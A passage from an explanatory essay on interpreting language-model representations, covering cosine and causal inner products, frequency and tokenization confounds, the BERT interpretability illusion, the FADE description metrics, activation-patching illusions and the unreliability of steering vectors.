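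This measure is an ordinary dot product between whitened unembedding vectors, so it has the same weaknesses. Golechha and colleagues reran experiments from a later paper by Park and colleagues on Gemma-2B. After whitening, *joy* and *sadness* were almost at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects gave the same pattern as animals did, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix. Random vectors with 2,048 coordinates, as in Gemma-2B, have cosines of only about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, so right angles between separable concepts are weak evidence that the product has recovered how the model organises meaning.

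The causal inner product is also not unique, since Park and colleagues derive a family of them and have no principle for choosing one. Researchers still use it, for example in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). But its derivation applies to a model's output, so using it to compare vectors from a middle layer needs separate justification.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which results stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Rotating all the vectors or rescaling them uniformly doesn't change their cosines or neighbour lists, but stretching some coordinates more than others can. If the vectors are centred first, adding the same offset to all of them has no effect either. How much this matters depends on where in the model the vectors come from. In standard attention, the dot product of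 one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and adjusting the keys to match doesn't change the model's function, but it can change the cosines between keys. It has no effect on the residual stream, from which most anchor methods take their vectors.

Yao and colleagues accept that cosines are facts about a trained model's particular weights, but they require evidence from several training runs before anyone treats such a fact as more general. For explaining a single model, the more serious difficulty is that the model usually doesn't compute the cosine between two contextual embeddings. It does compute the dot products of the final vector with the unembedding vectors, so these are the safer choice for explaining an output.

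### Frequency, word fragments and layers

Even a suitable measure will pick up properties other than meaning. Mu and Viswanath found that the average of static word vectors and their directions of greatest variance mostly reflect word frequency. A rare word can therefore have other rare words as neighbours simply because they are rare. Removing those directions reduces the effect, but would be a mistake when testing whether the model distinguishes common words from rare ones.

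Splitting words into tokens creates a different problem. If a tokenizer splits *belfry* into *b*, *elf* and *ry*, a left-to-right model computes the vector at *b* before processing the rest of the word, so that vector's neighbours can't reflect the meaning of *belfry* unless the earlier text makes the word predictable. The model computes the vector at *ry* after processing the whole word, but this vector may also represent what is likely to follow. Averaging the three vectors, as Timkey and van Schijndel did for split words, gives one vector per word but mixes these stages of processing. Comparing such an average with a single-token anchor could introduce differences unrelated to meaning.

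Scores from different layers aren't directly comparable either. A cosine of 0.7 would be slightly above average for two random words in GPT-2's layer 5 and far below average in its last layer. In LatentLens, by contrast, the best matches at layer 16 in two of the models mostly had cosines around 0.15 to 0.2 or 0.35 to 0.4. A search that pools anchors from several layers, as LatentLens does, could favour a layer because of its offset rather than its content. This might explain part of the Mid-Layer Leap, in which early image tokens matched text from later layers. The lack of evidence for rogue dimensions makes one version of this explanation less likely, but testing it properly would require standardising each layer's anchors separately and repeating the search.

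## Why a coherent list of neighbours can mislead

Correcting for offsets, rogue dimensions and hubs can bring the right anchors to the top of a list. A person still has to work out what those anchors have in common, and an answer that seems obvious can be wrong.

### The illusion in BERT

The best-known example concerns neurons, the individual units of a network. A neuron's activation for a given text is a single number. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run many sentences through the model and look for a pattern in those with the highest activations. In effect, they rank anchors along a direction and read one end of the list.

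*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) compares which sentences activate a neuron most strongly in each of four collections of text. A neuron's top sentences could share one clear pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have concluded that the neuron encodes a single, simple concept. Linear combinations of neurons had the same problem, so looking at directions instead of single neurons does not solve it.

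The study gives two reasons. BERT's embeddings place similar sentences in local clusters, and each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A made-up example shows how the two combine. Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and one collection contains recipes near (3, 0) and football reports near (0, 3). Their projections are about 2.4 and 1.8, so the top sentences are all recipes. A second collection contains weather forecasts near (2, 2) and love letters near (−1, 1), with projections of about 2.8 and −0.2, so its top sentences are all forecasts. A reader of the first collection would call the direction "cooking", and a reader of the second would call it "weather". Because sentences of the same kind lie close together, almost any direction will have a coherent group at its end.

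A direction can also have meaning in only one region of the space. It might order recipes from simple to elaborate but not order weather forecasts in any recognisable way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* therefore distinguishes local concepts from global ones.

Later research supports the warning about single labels. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) notes that one neuron often responds to diverse and seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and some newer methods give each neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using strongly activating texts from both chatbot conversations and web pages. Pooling two sources makes it less likely that a narrow corpus hides one of the concepts, but testing whether a description depends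 on the corpus would require keeping the sources separate and comparing them.

### Missing anchors, accidental similarities and mixtures

A misleading list can have at least three causes, and they need different remedies.

The right anchor may be missing from the reference set. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but whose automatic description was just "belt". If the reference set contained only single words, *belt* might be the best available anchor, and neighbours such as *buckle* and *waist* would make the wrong explanation more convincing. Adding longer phrases would help, as it did for *black hole*.

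The anchors may also share an accidental property. If the ten nearest anchors are all titles of medical papers, the vector might represent medicine, but it might equally represent titles, or texts without a verb. Deciding between these explanations requires anchors that fit some of them and not others, such as medical sentences that are not titles.

Finally, the vector may mix several concepts. Let h = (4, 3, 0), and suppose the reference set has twenty anchors about law near (1, 0, 0) and twenty about cooking near (0, 1, 0). The cosines are about 0.8 for law and 0.6 for cooking, so a list of the ten nearest anchors contains only law. The list is coherent but omits cooking, which is three quarters as strong. Adding more anchors about law would push cooking further down the ranking. One remedy is to subtract the component along (1, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 3, 0), and search again. With real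 vectors, this can also remove something the two concepts share.

### Distinctions without a human concept

In all three cases, a suitable description exists and the method has failed to find it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider the possibility that there is none. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Their formal argument goes as follows:

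1. Any set of internal states defines a property, which the states in the set have and all others lack.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one could number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are too many sets of states to number in this way. Some properties therefore have no description.

Real models store numbers with finite precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. One could in principle describe any property by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the description may be too long to be useful. They are right, because there are fewer than 2^N binary strings shorter than N symbols, so at least one property needs a description of N symbols or more. For a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, N is 2^65,536.

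The argument is valid, but it applies equally to the possible readings of a thermometer. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a set counts as a representation only if the model tracks it reliably and uses it in its computation, and they treat whether trained models contain xeno-representations as an open empirical question. Their examples are hypothetical.

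The existing evidence for human concepts in language models is biased, because researchers tend to search for concepts they can already name. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to contain many human concepts. But we can infer little about what else they contain from the number of human concepts researchers find. Neighbour lists have this bias in an extreme form, because every anchor is chosen to be readable.

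Pierucci and colleagues propose finding a xeno-representation by looking for a structure that recurs across contexts, has specific effects when researchers change it, and gives weak or unstable results when they try to label it. The last condition is the hardest to interpret, because a poor reference set also produces unstable labels. One of their imagined features responds to deceptive promises, deceptive cadences in music and exceptions that change the meaning of a legal rule. The label "a revised expectation" describes these only roughly, and the model's distinction might be more precise. But somebody who studied enough examples might learn that distinction and name it.

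### Random vectors and wrong labels

A coherent list is more convincing if random vectors don't produce equally coherent ones. Researchers can test this by running the same procedure on random vectors and having people label all the lists without knowing which are which. A stricter test uses an untrained model. In computer vision, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results whether or not the model had been trained. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in language models with random weights.

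Another control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each vector gets another vector's description. If the evaluation score hardly changes, it does not measure whether descriptions fit their vectors. Shuffling would not change the results of the word intrusion test or a classifier's accuracy, since neither uses the descriptions.

Labels can also be partly wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests measures by removing correct labels from some examples of a concept, or by adding the label to examples where it doesn't belong. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell, in per cent, for the final layer of an image classifier trained to recognise places:

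| Measure | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 48.1 | 98.9 |
| F1 | 56.8 | 98.9 |
| Correlation | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Cosine | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The pattern makes sense if recall is the share of strongly activating examples that have the label. Adding labels can't reduce that share, so a description as broad as "any place" would have perfect recall. Precision is then the share of labelled examples that activate the neuron strongly, and removing labels at random leaves it about the same on average. F1 combines the two but still missed many removed labels here, although it passed both tests almost perfectly in an earlier layer. Correlation and cosine were reliable in both layers.

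### Scoring a description

A description should also correctly predict examples that its writer didn't use. Feldhus and Kopf trace the most widely used automatic test of this to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Even a high score is hard to interpret, because it could reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns.

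It can also hide a mixture of concepts. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 10% with the best scores on a test of this kind. On their own measures, these were only slightly better than average in two respects, and in a third, purity, they were worse. Their framework, FADE, measures four things:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the description. Do they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do?
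- **Responsiveness.** Among existing texts, do those that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than those that don't?
- **Purity.** Do the strongest activations come only from texts that express the concept?
- **Faithfulness.** Does changing the feature's activation make the model write more about the concept?

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

score = |2 × (share of pairs in which the concept text has the higher activation) − 1|

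Each pair has one text that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. Purity is the average precision, which is computed by ranking the texts from highest to lowest activation and averaging the precision at each text that expresses the concept.

Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose that only one text expresses the concept, and that 10 of 1,000 other texts activate the feature more strongly. The concept text scores higher in 99% of the pairs, so responsiveness is 0.98. But it ranks 11th, so purity is 1/11 ≈ 0.09, and someone reading the top ten texts would see no example of the concept.

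For faithfulness, the model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors. If R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any factor, then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if this is negative. An increase from 5% to 24%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

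Puri and colleagues compared four kinds of description for 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-2b:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published descriptions from the website Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Characteristic words of the activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Output tokens that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
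| Their own summaries of the activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The method in the third row uses the unembedding matrix as anchors. Its descriptions were the best at predicting what the feature makes the model write but the worst for clarity, because they contain no information about what activates the feature. Anchors from the input and the output can therefore give different but correct explanations of the same feature.

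The features also scored higher than the same model's ordinary neurons for responsiveness (neurons: 0.74) and purity (neurons: 0.61). Sparse autoencoders thus reduce the mixing of concepts but do not eliminate it. The neurons scored higher for clarity (0.67), perhaps because the features represent narrower concepts that are harder to describe. When the autoencoder had 65,000 features instead of 16,000, the clarity of the researchers' own descriptions fell from 0.57 to 0.46.

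These figures depend on labels from GPT-4o mini, which identified only 79% of the texts that GPT-4o had labelled as clear examples of a concept. Both the framework and *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which adopts the same four measures, also discard texts that partially express a concept. Leaving out these texts probably makes the descriptions look more precise than they are.

The faithfulness scores are low, just 0.01 for the neurons. Even that may be too high, because the formula takes the highest of several shares, and one of them will usually exceed R₀ by chance. On the other hand, the formula gives no credit to a neuron that suppresses a concept. It also doesn't check whether the altered text still makes sense.

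### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Feldhus and Kopf call for more causal tests because most automatic measures are based on correlations. But an intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show for a method called activation patching. To test a direction v of length 1, one runs the model on two inputs, A and B, and gives B's vector the projection that A's vector has:

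patched h_B = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v) v

If the output changes to the one expected for A, the direction seems to carry the information that distinguishes the inputs.

Their example is a tiny network that turns a number x into the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output is x. The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose input A is 5 and input B is 1. Patching from A into B along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to B's vector (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for A, although the network never normally uses this direction to pass on the number. The patch works because it uses the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate to change the second,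 which activates a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. In one test sentence, Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, and the model should name *Mary* as the recipient. The researchers looked for a direction that carries information about which name came first to later layers, using an optimiser to find the one with the largest effect. Patching along such a direction inside the small neural network of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But replacing all the activations there increased the preference by 8%, which suggests that this part of the model does not normally supply the information.

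To check, they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. If the direction carried the information, patching along the rest should work about as well, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model on average favoured the wrong name. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%. This is mildly reassuring for anchor methods, since most explain vectors from the residual stream.

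In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as an ordinary part of how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the removal test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the part of the third coordinate's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

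This result depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5. The remaining part of the misleading direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore shows that the test can fail to detect bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch in layer 8 changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model share this task, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. A successful edit shows that changing a direction can change the model's output. Showing that the model normally uses that direction also requires evidence that ordinary inputs vary along the part of it that can affect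 later layers.

An edit that hardly changes a model's output can mislead too, because the model may still have been using the edited part. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when researchers disable one part of a model, another part that is normally inactive can take over and keep the output nearly the same.

### Unreliable steering

Steering adds a direction to a model's vectors while it generates text. The direction is often a semantic axis between examples with and without some behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such directions on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, using 36 sets of two-answer questions. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

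Steering tended to work better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in roughly the same direction as their average, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along that direction. Researchers can check both properties before they name an axis. A stable average does not guarantee that steering will work well, because 150 pairs usually gave almost the same direction as 500 (a cosine above 0.95), even for many behaviours that were hard to steer.

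Braun also built the directions from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, cosines between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, partly because some directions came from the token before the answer and others from the answer itself. Yet they steered about equally well on average. Ranking anchors along two directions with a cosine of 0.07 could put completely different words at the top of each list, so successful steering doesn't show which list describes the behaviour.
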